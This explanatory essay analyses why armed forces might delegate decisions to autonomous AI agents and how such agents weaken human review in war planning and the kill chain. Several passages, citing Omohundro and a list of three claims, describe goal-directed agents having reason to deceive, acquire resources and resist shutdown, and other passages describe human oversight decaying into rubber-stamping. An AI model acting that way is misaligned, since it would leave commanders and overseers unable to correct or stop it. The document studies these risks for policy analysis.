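# Why militaries might want autonomous AI, and the debate over AI in war planning

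## Tools, agents and the stages of military planning

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that otherwise takes human perception or judgment, such as picking out vehicles in drone footage, matching a radar track to an intercepted radio call, drafting a plan of attack, or steering a missile in its last seconds of flight. In many of these uses, a person reviews the software's output and decides what to do. Some armed forces also want to give software a goal to pursue with little human input. The US military revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes a shift from systems in which a human starts each action to systems in which AI starts it and humans monitor.

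The terms "tool" and "agent" help to distinguish these kinds of system. They come from an argument about AI in general, not about war.

### Tool AI and agent AI

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was looking into the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of AI far more intelligent than people. He discussed it by phone and email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. In the transcript they edited together (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky imagines a very powerful program that only reports. It predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores the outcomes against what the user wants, and displays the highest-scoring action. His model was Google Maps, which compares routes to a destination and shows the best one. The driver still controls the car and can ask for a different route or ignore the advice.

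Tallinn suggested that a developer could easily turn such a program into one that acts, just by adding a main loop. This short master program would repeatedly query the predictor for the best next move towards a fixed goal and carry out each move. Karnofsky thought Tallinn was probably right.

A year later Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, described the distinction as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, based on an existing data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including A, its probable intermediate effects, and other actions that also score well on P. An agent executes A. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could work either way, since it spoke its answers on air but could as easily have listed its best candidates with a score for each.

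The definition is stricter than it looks about data. A tool takes D as fixed, and if more information would improve the answer, its output includes a suggestion of what to collect and why. On a battlefield, a tool would recommend sending a drone to look behind the hill, and an agent would send the drone. (Karnofsky did allow a tool a few safe ways of fetching data, which its programmers would settle in advance, so the edge is a little soft.)

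A tool AI works out an answer or a plan and shows it to a person, who decides whether to act on it. An agent AI works out what would achieve a goal and then does it, choosing steps along the way. People disagree about whether tools can compete with agents. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they will lose out.

### How a language model becomes an agent

Karnofsky was writing about route planners and quiz machines, but much of the current military interest is in language models, which learn from text and produce text in reply. A language model by itself is close to the tool end of the spectrum. It answers the question a person types, then does nothing until the person types again.

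It becomes an agent when developers run it in a loop, with a memory and with access to other software. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, sets out the cycle. The model takes in the goal and the situation, plans the steps, and calls on outside software for one of them: a database query, a search, a piece of code, a command to a sensor. It then checks the result against the goal, and if there is more to do it goes round again. A record of earlier steps stays in memory, so what happened in the third round can change the plan in the ninth. This is more or less Tallinn's main loop, with a language model in the predictor's place. (Programmers call the outside software "tools", which is a different sense of the word from Karnofsky's.)

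Davidovic gives the example of a commander who orders an agent to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". The agent could break that order into sub-goals, such as surveillance coverage, threat identification and coordination of interceptors, and reorder them as soon as a new radar track appears, without waiting for a person. Programmers of older automated systems had to specify the goals in advance, so a commander could not tell the system in the middle of an operation that there might be a hostage on one of the trucks and ask which one. Davidovic offers these cases as illustrations, thinks it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents, and knows of no public evidence that a language model runs Lattice, the defence company Anduril's battle-management platform.

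### Three questions inside "autonomy"

People call all of this "autonomous", which makes it easy to miss at least three questions: who sets the goal, who chooses the means, and who carries them out.

A gunner who picks out a tank and fires a homing missile at it has chosen both the goal and the means, and the missile only carries them out. Planning software that proposes a way to take a town helps choose the means, while people still set the goal and carry out the plan. With the order about sector 7, people set only the goal. Even then, their control over the goal is limited, because the agent writes its own sub-goals and what counts as a goal depends on a person's role. For example, destroying a bridge is a means for the general but the whole goal for the pilot.

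Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. They define it as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they rank agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for help, while a consultant gives feedback and direction as the agent leads. A program that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background therefore has far more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action.

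Their running example is a piece of economic research, but the US military makes a similar distinction. The Congressional Research Service notes that its definitions of autonomous weapons rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and attacking targets, not on technical sophistication. As Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out, the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys radar emitters, arguably counts as an autonomous weapon. The definitions exclude a language model that only drafts campaign plans, even though it is far more capable than the Harpy.

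### Four levels of a war

AI can be used in war at four levels. From highest to lowest, they are the political decision to go to war, the campaign plan, the choice of targets and the individual attack.

A campaign plan turns a political aim into military objectives, forces and a timetable. Staff officers usually draft several courses of action, each a complete option for reaching a military objective, and the commander compares them before choosing one. Decision-support systems, such as the US military's Maven, are software that can gather data and recommend options to a commander or political leader. Such a system is tool AI so long as a person makes the choice.

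The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to each, based on the commander's objectives and the forces available. Under this doctrine, even a crucial part of an enemy system matters as a target only so far as it supports enemy actions that the commander has to affect. The doctrine separates deliberate targeting, where there is time to put the target into a plan, from dynamic targeting, where the target turns up too late for that. A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff describes a targeting cycle that starts with the commander's objectives, goes on to developing targets, analysing capabilities, assigning forces and carrying out missions, and ends with assessing the results.

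A single attack follows a sequence of steps called the kill chain. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* lists six: find (detect a possible target), fix (pin down its position), track (follow it), target (choose a weapon and get approval), engage (attack) and assess (check the result). The Department of Defense (2018) uses the same terms for dynamic targeting. Writers often use "kill chain" more broadly, to cover everything from raw intelligence to the strike. Davidovic does this, and expects language-model agents to be used mostly before the strike, in merging sensor data, analysing intelligence and managing the battle.

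A human is "in the loop" if a person must approve each attack, and "on the loop" if a person watches and can stop one. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) instead distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model.

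Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. The same weapon can be classed either way. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack, which puts that person in the loop. US policy doesn't require either arrangement. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that there is no rule requiring a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite one.

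The directive covers only weapons. Software that drafts a campaign plan appears to fall outside it, and according to Just Security, it is unclear where agents that propose courses of action would belong. The terms in the 2023 version describe a single attack fairly exactly but cover little of the planning above that level. In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

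### An example: reopening a strait

Suppose a government depends on trade through a narrow strait, and a hostile neighbour has closed it with mines, fast boats and coastal anti-ship missiles. The government wants the strait reopened.

Its ministers first have to decide whether to use force at all. A tool would estimate how soon shipping might resume, and how likely a wider war would be, under sanctions, naval escorts or air strikes. It would also list what those estimates depend on. The ministers could rule out strikes on the mainland and run it again. An agent would have the goal of reopening the strait and the authority to act on it. It might send warnings and move ships into position, and if its forecasts showed that pressure was failing, it would order the first strike.

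Suppose the ministers choose force and order a commander to reopen the strait within thirty days. A tool drafts three courses of action: clearing the mines under escort, destroying the missile batteries before any minesweeper goes in, or seizing an island that overlooks the channel. It gives a timetable and estimated losses for each, and the commander picks one or tells the staff to do more work on them. An agent chooses a plan itself and issues the orders. If it starts by clearing the mines under escort and the minesweepers fall behind schedule in the second week, it switches to destroying the missile batteries, because its goal is to reopen the strait within thirty days, not to follow a particular plan.

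The next stage is choosing targets. A tool ranks the candidates, which include launchers, the radars that guide them, a mine depot, and a bridge that supply trucks cross. It lists the expected effect of striking each one and the risk to civilians, and officers remove any they do not accept. An agent, by contrast, compiles the list, checks each target against rules that people wrote earlier, assigns aircraft, and revises the list as reports come in. Whether the bridge belongs on the list depends on the campaign plan. Cutting the supply road achieves little if the plan is to clear mines in a few days, but it may achieve a great deal if the plan is to keep pressure on the coast for a month.

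Finally, a launcher rolls out of a tunnel. A tool detects it in the drone's video, works out its position, tracks it along the road and suggests a weapon. An officer looks at the picture and decides whether to approve the shot. An agent at this level is an autonomous weapon, here a drone ordered to patrol forty kilometres of coast and destroy launchers. It selects this launcher and attacks. An officer on the loop might have a few seconds before impact to call off the attack.

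A government can make different choices at different levels. It could have humans plan the campaign and send out autonomous drones, or let an AI agent run the campaign while an officer approves every shot. In the second arrangement, a human is in the loop for each attack, but software selects which attacks the officer considers.

### What the evidence has to answer

One question is what an armed force would gain by letting a system act without a person's approval, and whether it would gain as much in a month-long campaign as in missile defence, where there are only seconds to respond. Another is whether tools and agents can still be told apart in war. A goal such as "reopen the strait" can be pursued in many ways. An officer who approves two hundred recommendations in a shift may be approving them in name only because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's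 own judgment or other evidence.

Other questions are factual. What have governments asked for, and where do they say they will stop? Can a company that builds an AI model refuse some military uses of it? What have autonomous weapons and planning systems done in recent wars? When a language model makes a state's decisions in a wargame, a simulated conflict between opposing sides, does it tend towards escalation, meaning a more violent or more dangerous level of conflict? Would it behave the same way in a real headquarters? Experiments on people raise the same doubt, because an officer at a screen in a laboratory knows that nobody will die.

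## Theory: why armed forces would prefer AI that acts on its own

An armed force gives up a check on its own violence when it lets a system act without a person's approval, so it needs a reason to do so. Writers on the subject offer about six: enemies jam radio links, people react slowly, trained operators are scarce, software is cheap to copy, soldiers die, and a rival may hand decisions to AI first. Some of these are strong reasons to let a drone act on its own but are almost irrelevant to using AI to plan a campaign.

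### Jammed radio links

An operator flies a remote-controlled drone by radio. Video comes down the link and commands go up it. An enemy can jam the link by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies, as both armies in Ukraine do. The drone can then no longer show the operator a target or receive permission to attack it. A drone that carries its own targeting software doesn't need the link. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) names jamming as one of two limits on remote-controlled weapons that autonomous weapons could overcome. (The other is the supply of operators.)

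Jamming is a good reason for a small amount of autonomy. If the operator chose the target before the link failed, the drone only has to keep tracking it for the last stretch, and the US directive classes such a drone as a semi-autonomous weapon. It has to be an autonomous weapon only if it must find targets after losing contact. Militaries can also get around jamming in other ways, such as trailing a fibre-optic cable behind the drone. Jamming also stops a person on the loop from calling off an attack, just as it stops an operator from approving one.

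### Reaction time

In *Autonomous systems are imminent*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2013) argued that militaries would want autonomous systems mainly for their speed. He pointed out that a system can act only at human speed if a person has to be involved in every new action, which is already a reason to remove people from decisions in financial markets, where milliseconds matter. He thought the pressure was strongest in war. A missile-defence system such as Israel's Iron Dome has to launch an interceptor before the incoming rocket lands, and people can die if the decision is slow. He also cited a 2010 US Air Force report which predicted that humans would be the weakest part of a wide array of systems by 2030.

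The post draws on Omohundro's 2014 paper, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*. The paper also warns that designers under this pressure will build systems that act more or less rationally towards a goal, and that such systems tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers are very careful. Omohundro proposes starting with limited systems that engineers can mathematically prove are safe.

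Missile defence is an easy case for autonomy because the target is a rocket whose purpose is clear. Combat between machines is a harder case. If one side's drones decide in two seconds and the other side's wait twenty for an operator, the slower side will often lose, however good its operators' judgment. Each side's automation therefore leaves the other less time to respond. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists this among the ways a race could make war more likely, since leaders in a crisis would have less time to decide. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, talked to 80,000 Hours about the end point of this process, a "battlefield singularity" at which machines make the decisions in large-scale war.

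### Amdahl's law and the kill chain

Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to make the argument about speed more exact. Speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to the time that step takes, so as the other steps get faster, the slowest accounts for more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the rest of the program can't make those decisions more than twice as fast.

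Suppose a kill chain takes 60 minutes, of which machines take M = 50 and a human review takes H = 10. Removing the review makes the chain faster by a factor of (M + H)/M, or 1.2. That saves a sixth of the time, and a commander might well think a check on every strike is worth the extra 10 minutes. If better software cuts the machines' time to 1 minute and the review still takes 10, the chain takes 11 minutes with the review and 1 minute without it, so removing the review makes it 11 times as fast.

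| Machine time (minutes) | Chain with review | Chain without review | Speed-up from removing the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 50 | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 2 times |
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 times |

Skipping the review saves ten minutes in every row, though, and whether that matters depends on the target. If a missile launcher leaves its tunnel for half an hour, the fastest chain can hit it and the slowest can't, with or without the review. If the launcher is out for only five minutes, the fastest chain can hit it only without the review. A bridge stays where it is, so the eleven-fold figure is not a reason to skip the review of a strike on one.

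An armed force can also keep a human reviewer but allow less time for the review. If the review takes one minute, the whole chain takes two, and a person is still in the loop, at least formally. Gwern regards this kind of compromise as unstable and points to signs that operational pressure was turning American drone crews into rubber stamps.

Amdahl's law doesn't account for mistakes, which human review is meant to catch. Gwern uses "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team, to argue that past a certain point the person introduces more mistakes than they correct. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the human players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the human on the other team made an error, sometimes just a misclick.

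I would not carry that over to war without a discount.

Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise on millions of games. In war, a human reviewer may know something missing from the software's data, such as that a warehouse became a shelter last week.

### Scarce operators and cheap copies

Autonomy could reduce the number of people needed to operate drones. Keeping one remotely controlled drone in the air around the clock takes three pilots working eight-hour shifts, so a thousand drones would need three thousand pilots, before allowing for leave or training. If one supervisor could watch twenty autonomous drones, 150 people would be enough. Gwern reports that the US Air Force has found it extremely difficult to hire and keep enough drone pilots.

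Omohundro also points out that software can be copied cheaply and quickly, but a system that needs a lot of human help is much more expensive to replicate. He was writing about programs that run small online businesses, such as renting out storage space. Similarly, once an armed force has a drone that works alone, the next one costs only the hardware, whereas another piloted drone also needs another pilot. A force that can build autonomous drones by the thousand can afford to lose most of them.

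Copying an AI system also copies its faults. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), in a passage that Gizmodo quotes, describes an autonomous weapon that keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, while others of the same type fail in the same way at the same time. If hacking or an unexpected interaction turned them on their own side, the result would be "mass fratricide". A bad software update across a fleet could endanger many more people than one tired pilot in a single aircraft.

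### Risk to soldiers

Governments would rather lose machines than soldiers. This is a reason to want uncrewed weapons, but only indirectly a reason to want autonomous ones, because remote control already takes the pilot off the battlefield, as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* acknowledges. Autonomy can protect more soldiers where operators have to work close enough to the front for the enemy to find them, or where replacing whole units of soldiers would take more operators than a country has.

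The same benefit worries critics, because a government that risks none of its own soldiers may face less scrutiny at home when it attacks. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that putting fewer soldiers at risk makes it easier to start and escalate conflicts, and that with fewer people on the battlefield, journalists and civilian leaders would find it harder to learn what happened there. Some governments might see that as another advantage.

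### Whether agents also decide better

The arguments so far would hold even if a tool and an agent always reached the same decision, because the agent would act on it sooner or more cheaply. Gwern argues that agents will also reach better decisions, because they can choose what information to gather. An agent can always behave like a tool by reporting and doing nothing else, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

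Davidovic gives two examples of how this could work in military intelligence. In the first, a radar measures a vehicle's speed as 45 miles an hour and a camera measures it as 38. An agent that knows something about both sensors could recognise a single vehicle, where simpler software might report two. In the second, a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports a small convoy, and an intercepted request for fuel doesn't match. The agent could treat the mismatch as a clue and send another sensor to look. Karnofsky's tool could recommend sending the sensor, but a person would have to order it, and in a fast-moving fight the convoy might be gone by then.

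The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. He thinks most of a system's intelligence comes from training a very large model to make predictions from fixed data, and that turning the model into a chatbot or an agent takes only a small addition. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, he put the prediction stage at 99.9% of the computation. That figure is out of date, because developers have since used much more computation for training by trial and error. Barak does not claim that tools can deliver all the benefits of agents, or that humans must always stay in the loop.

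If he is right, a headquarters that uses only planning tools would get plans nearly as good as an agent's, because the tool and the agent would share the same underlying model. His reply does not help when communications are jammed or a duel lasts two seconds. It also implies that a tool is easy to convert into an agent, much as Tallinn suggested with his main loop.

### Fear of a rival, worked as a game

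Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) write in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* that armed forces may believe more agentic systems would give them an advantage over adversaries who wait for human decisions. The paper adds that if one of them introduces such a system, it could upset the balance of power and force the others into an unsafe "race to the bottom", as with nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. A race could start even if the perceived advantage doesn't exist. Chan and colleagues think that total bans may be hard to introduce and maintain, and that it may be easier to stop the technology from spreading beyond a few advanced countries.

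A two-player game shows when the race happens. Two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to delegate attack decisions to AI. If both hold back, each gets 3. A state that delegates alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. If both delegate, neither gains an advantage and each gets 2. Every state that delegates also loses c through accidents, which include friendly fire, mistaken strikes on civilians and clashes that nobody ordered. The numbers are illustrative. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

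| | B holds back | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 − c |
| **A delegates** | 4 − c, 1 | 2 − c, 2 − c |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 − c by delegating. If B delegates, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 − c by delegating. In both cases, delegating is better only if c is below 1, so A doesn't have to guess what B will do.

When c is 0.5, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by delegating whatever the other does, so both delegate and get 1.5 each, half of what they would get if both held back. When c is 1.5, both hold back without needing a treaty.

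Now suppose c is really 1.5 but both governments believe it is 0.5. Both delegate, and each ends up with 0.5 instead of 3. If only A makes the mistake, A gets 2.5 and B gets 1, and B still does better by holding back than by delegating too. In this game, one government's error hurts both countries, but a race starts only if both make it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) notes that strategic defeat is an immediate danger, while AI that departs from its makers' aims is a future one. The paper models a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient, or U = m₁ − ψm₂, with ψ above zero. A state that slows down for safety loses security if its rival keeps going. The formula has no term for accidents, which amounts to setting c at zero. A defence ministry can easily make the same mistake by comparing only capabilities.

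Suppose instead that a state that holds back alone gets 0 rather than 1, because falling behind might lose it a war. Delegating against a restrained rival is still better only if c is below 1, but delegating against a rival that has delegated is now better if c is below 2. With c at 1.5, each state would hold back if it expected the other to, and delegate if it didn't. This is a trust dilemma, which *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers the better model of a race to build superintelligent AI, given the dangers. Two governments that know how harmful accidents would be could still race out of fear. Reliable inspection could prevent that, because each would hold back once it knew the other had. In the prisoner's dilemma, that knowledge would not be enough, because each state gains by delegating even if it knows its rival is holding back.

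*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle such games, presents this choice as a prisoner's dilemma facing the defence minister of a mid-sized state. In the published example, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits.

### How large is the accident cost?

People who study these weapons disagree about c. A 2015 Defense One article argued that some failures will always occur, because testers can harden a system only against known risks and an enemy will look for the others. It proposed "human circuit breakers" who could halt a failing system, modelled on the trading halts that regulators introduced after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a market crash costs only money, while autonomous weapons could escalate a fight before humans could intervene.

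CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, by contrast, found that the commonly voiced concerns pose little real risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire, partly because they don't account for the larger process in which armed forces use weapons. This argument is fair when a staff is involved in using the weapon, but weaker when a force removes steps from that process to gain speed.

Commanders have their own reason to set c high. They need to predict what their forces will do. Davidovic notes that an agent with a memory may act differently in two situations that look identical to an observer, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether the agent knew something the observer didn't or made a mistake. An infantry officer whose soldiers have to advance underneath a drone swarm has good reason to prefer simpler, more predictable drones.

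Such worries seem unlikely to hold back deployment. Chan and colleagues accept that likely failures are a barrier, but a weak one compared with hype and heavy investment. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of very bad outcomes and the prospect of a hacked drone fleet may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

### From a drone to a campaign plan

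Chan and colleagues measure agency by how far a system works out its own method, how directly it acts on the world, how strongly it pursues a set objective, and how far ahead it plans. Jamming and reaction time are reasons to let software act directly, but not to let it plan a month ahead.

The practical reasons for autonomy mostly don't apply at headquarters. A commander can read a draft plan without a radio link to the front. A campaign needs only one commander, so the shortage of drone pilots and the ease of copying AI don't matter there. The person who approves the plan is usually already far from the fighting, so replacing them with AI would do little to keep people out of danger.

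Speed also matters less. In the example of the strait, suppose the staff takes three days to draft a plan, the commander takes one day to choose, and the operation takes 26. Once software cuts the drafting to an hour, removing the commander would make the planning 25 times faster, but it would shorten the whole effort only from about 27 days to 26, less than 4%. Sweeping mines is the slow step, so Amdahl's law becomes an argument for keeping the commander. The commander's delay matters more if the plan needs revising every few hours, because it then recurs each time.

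*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes much the same distinction between tactics and strategy. Drexler expects competition to push armed forces to hand over tactical tasks such as missile guidance to AI. In strategy, the stakes are higher, there is more time, and people may not agree on what counts as success. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders lose little by choosing among them. They can also approve fast responses in advance. For example, US planners have revised nuclear strategy over decades, and it still allows immediate retaliation. Drexler expects senior leaders to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

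This is part of his proposal that advanced AI should consist of bounded services that each perform a particular kind of task. An armed force might use one to translate intercepted messages, another to plan supply routes and a third to suggest targets, with officers deciding what to do with the results. Scott Alexander objects in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* that if services are less effective than an agent, there will eventually be pressure to build the agent. He also wonders how a service could plan a defence against nuclear attack when there are few past examples to learn from. Drexler answers that a system can have broad knowledge and still be a service.

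Drexler suggests that leaders under time pressure could scan a menu of presumably excellent options and make a quick "gut choice". They would formally keep their authority, but this would not be much of a check on the software that produced the options.

Nuclear weapons are also an exception to his view that strategy leaves time to think, because a leader who expects to die before giving an order has a reason to delegate even the decision to launch. The Soviet Union built a system known as "dead hand" to retaliate if an attack destroyed its leadership. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites it as a precedent for automating launch decisions. The paper suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, though it grants that delegating to AI could make decisions more rational.

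Fear of a rival and the hope of better decisions are both reasons to delegate campaign planning to AI. A general who believes that the enemy's AI replans every hour will not want to wait a day for a staff meeting. Delegation could also happen without anyone choosing it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which overseers check an AI's work carefully at first, stop after months or years without needing to correct anything, and then give it vaguer and larger tasks. Most of the story is about companies, but Hendrycks expects countries to face the same competition. An air-defence AI might build up that kind of record in a single war, because overseers could check hundreds of interceptions. An AI that plans campaigns would have only a handful of real campaigns to be judged on, so any long run of successes would have to come from exercises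 and simulations.

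## Theory: what a goal of war does to the difference between tool and agent

A defence ministry's planning software can still pose problems when used against an enemy, even if the ministry is right that it is only a tool. When the ministry says this to critics, it might mean that the software has no aims of its own, that an officer approves everything it proposes, or that it stops when told to.

There are three separate claims about what can go wrong:

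- An obedient tool can serve a harmful human goal.
- A tool whose plans people carry out unread works like an agent.
- An agent with a goal against an opponent has reason to deceive, to gather resources and to resist shutdown.

They depend on different conditions, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

### An obedient tool in a harmful war

In the example of the strait, the hostile neighbour's headquarters could use the same planning software. If one of its admirals asked how to close the channel, a tool in Karnofsky's sense would do exactly what was asked. It would compare possible minefields, put the one that stops the most shipping at the top of the list, and wait for further instructions.

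This claim holds whenever software is good at serving a harmful goal, even if the software is neither autonomous nor faulty. Even *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article sceptical of AI catastrophe, grants that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with AI systems, though it sees little sign that the systems act on motives of their own. *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticises alignment, the effort to make AI follow human intentions and values. It concludes from the US campaign in Iran that a model can follow its user's intentions closely in a war that the user should not be fighting.

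The claim doesn't by itself show that AI is different, because a map or a rifle can also serve a bad cause. But AI could change how many people have to cooperate. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a 2026 forum post, notes that one percent of East Germany's population informed for the Stasi, on top of its full-time staff, and that the KGB purged its own ranks to keep them loyal. AI could give whoever controls the models a bureaucracy that never leaks, blows the whistle or disobeys an illegal order. The post's example is a tax agency whose leaders investigate their political enemies on a large scale. In a military, a human analyst ordered to put a hospital on a target list can refuse or call a journalist.

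Developers can restore part of the check by training a model to refuse such orders. The model is then less of an obedient tool, and someone has to decide which orders it refuses. Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon over its model Claude was partly about who should decide.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, asks whether current practice is likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than what makes an instrument of violence legally compliant. Calling the software a tool doesn't help to answer Schwarz's question.

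### Plans that people approve unread

A tool's plans take effect only through people. But if officers would have approved a worse plan just as readily, the software has in effect made the decision and the officers have only added a delay. The claim about unread plans therefore applies only when approval of a plan doesn't depend on its contents.

Suppose software proposes 200 targets in a shift and 20 of them are mistakes. A careful officer approves 95% of the sound proposals and 20% of the mistaken ones, so 175 strikes go ahead and 4 of them are mistakes. An officer who approves 95% of everything lets 190 go ahead, and 19 are mistakes. That is one in ten, the same share as in the original list, so the review has not lowered the error rate. An inspector who saw only the approval rates, 87.5% and 95%, would struggle to tell the two officers apart, because even a careful reviewer approves most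 proposals when the software is good.

Some output is also much easier to check than the rest. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, points out that operators can in principle verify whether a classifier (software that sorts images into categories) has correctly identified an enemy vehicle, and retrain it if it hasn't. Language models that analyse intelligence or plan operations are harder to check, because nobody can tell that a plan for reopening a strait is right just by looking at it. The US military is already trying out such planners. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base that was assigned to build courses of action in 2025.

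Reviewers may also get worse at the job. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders develop intuition through practice, and that headquarters full of AI give them less practice. They also warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same models and nobody is left who thinks differently enough to notice what the models miss. By the same reasoning, a commander who asks a second copy of a model to check the first copy's plan gets little independent review.

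One remaining difference between a tool and an agent is how people can stop it. If officers stop trusting a tool, they can stop carrying out its plans and nothing more happens, whereas an agent that can issue orders carries on until someone cuts it off.

### Davidovic's argument that approval loses its content

Davidovic argues that asking officers to read more carefully, as most proposals for fixing the problem of unread plans do, won't be enough when language-model agents have prepared what the officers read.

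In Davidovic's example, a commander asks an AI agent which of several trucks has a hostage on it. The agent searches all the sensor data, finds that three cameras picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothing, and gives a probable answer with its reasoning. If it names the second truck, the commander might then approve a strike on the others. Davidovic identifies four features that make an agent useful for this kind of work, and each moves part of the decision away from the commander.

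The first is initiative. The agent chooses whether to send another drone for a closer look and when to consult a person. In older systems, designers set how uncertain the software had to be before it consulted a person. An agent might remember that tree shade made a vehicle's colour look different last time, and go ahead without consulting anyone even though its confidence is lower than usual. Programmers can write a rule about when to consult a person, but a language model will still interpret it.

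The agent also relies on interpretation when it infers the presence of a hostage from a patch of blue, which could have been a tarpaulin. Language models are opaque and partly random, so it may be impossible to establish afterwards why the agent read the images as it did, or who is responsible if it was wrong.

Goal-directedness means that the agent works from its own sub-goals. In the order about sector 7, for example, the commander wanted to keep the hostage alive. If the convoy splits up, the agent uses its own version of that aim to decide which trucks to keep watching.

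Finally, an agent's memory of earlier battles can affect its current assessments. It might rate an area as low-threat, then raise the rating six hours later because a new radar pattern resembles one that came before an ambush. A commander who doesn't know about that ambush can't easily judge the new rating.

Davidovic describes the overall effect as a shift of "normative and epistemic authority", meaning the right to make choices that matter morally and legally, and the right and duty to form the beliefs behind them.

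People want human judgment in the kill chain for the sake of safety, responsibility, human dignity or the stability of institutions. Davidovic proposes a modest minimum standard that any of these would require: human judgment must be a key part of the ordinary explanation of why a strike hit one target and not another. That explanation usually depends on the aims of the mission and the data about possible targets. If agents process both, a person's approval explains very little, even if the strike could not have gone ahead without it.

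### Objections and replies

Davidovic considers three objections. One is that people exercise judgment when they develop and test the agent, and that international proposals already count this as a form of human control. Davidovic agrees that a person need not decide at every step, but replies that judgment can be too far removed from the result. If an agent rewrites its sub-goals during a battle, neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's can explain what it did.

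A critic could also say that people can monitor the agent as it works. Davidovic doubts that anyone could follow so many steps in real time without a second AI to interpret them. The supervisors would then be judging whether the agent was working properly, not whether a truck was a lawful target. Davidovic leaves open whether this kind of supervision would be enough.

The last objection is that a person still makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic answers with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor files charges. People would explain the mistake by pointing to what the officer left out, not to the prosecutor's decision to file charges.

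*AI Enabled Decisions* (E-International Relations, 2022) made a similar point about military staffs. A decision is the output of a process, so software used early in that process can take away human control even if a person makes the final decision. The article compares this to a recipe in which someone swaps the nutmeg for chilli powder before the diner sits down.

The prosecutor analogy is persuasive about hidden evidence but less so about delegation in general. Commanders have always relied on intelligence officers to sift evidence. Davidovic can reply that those officers are people, so human judgment still explains the strike. But the prosecutor went wrong because the video was missing, not because someone else had collected the evidence. A commander who can open the raw footage, ask what the agent discarded and send an analyst to check regains some of that judgment. These checks take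 time, so they may be impossible when the target is a moving truck but quite feasible when the staff has three days to examine a campaign plan. The argument is therefore stronger for battle management than for planning.

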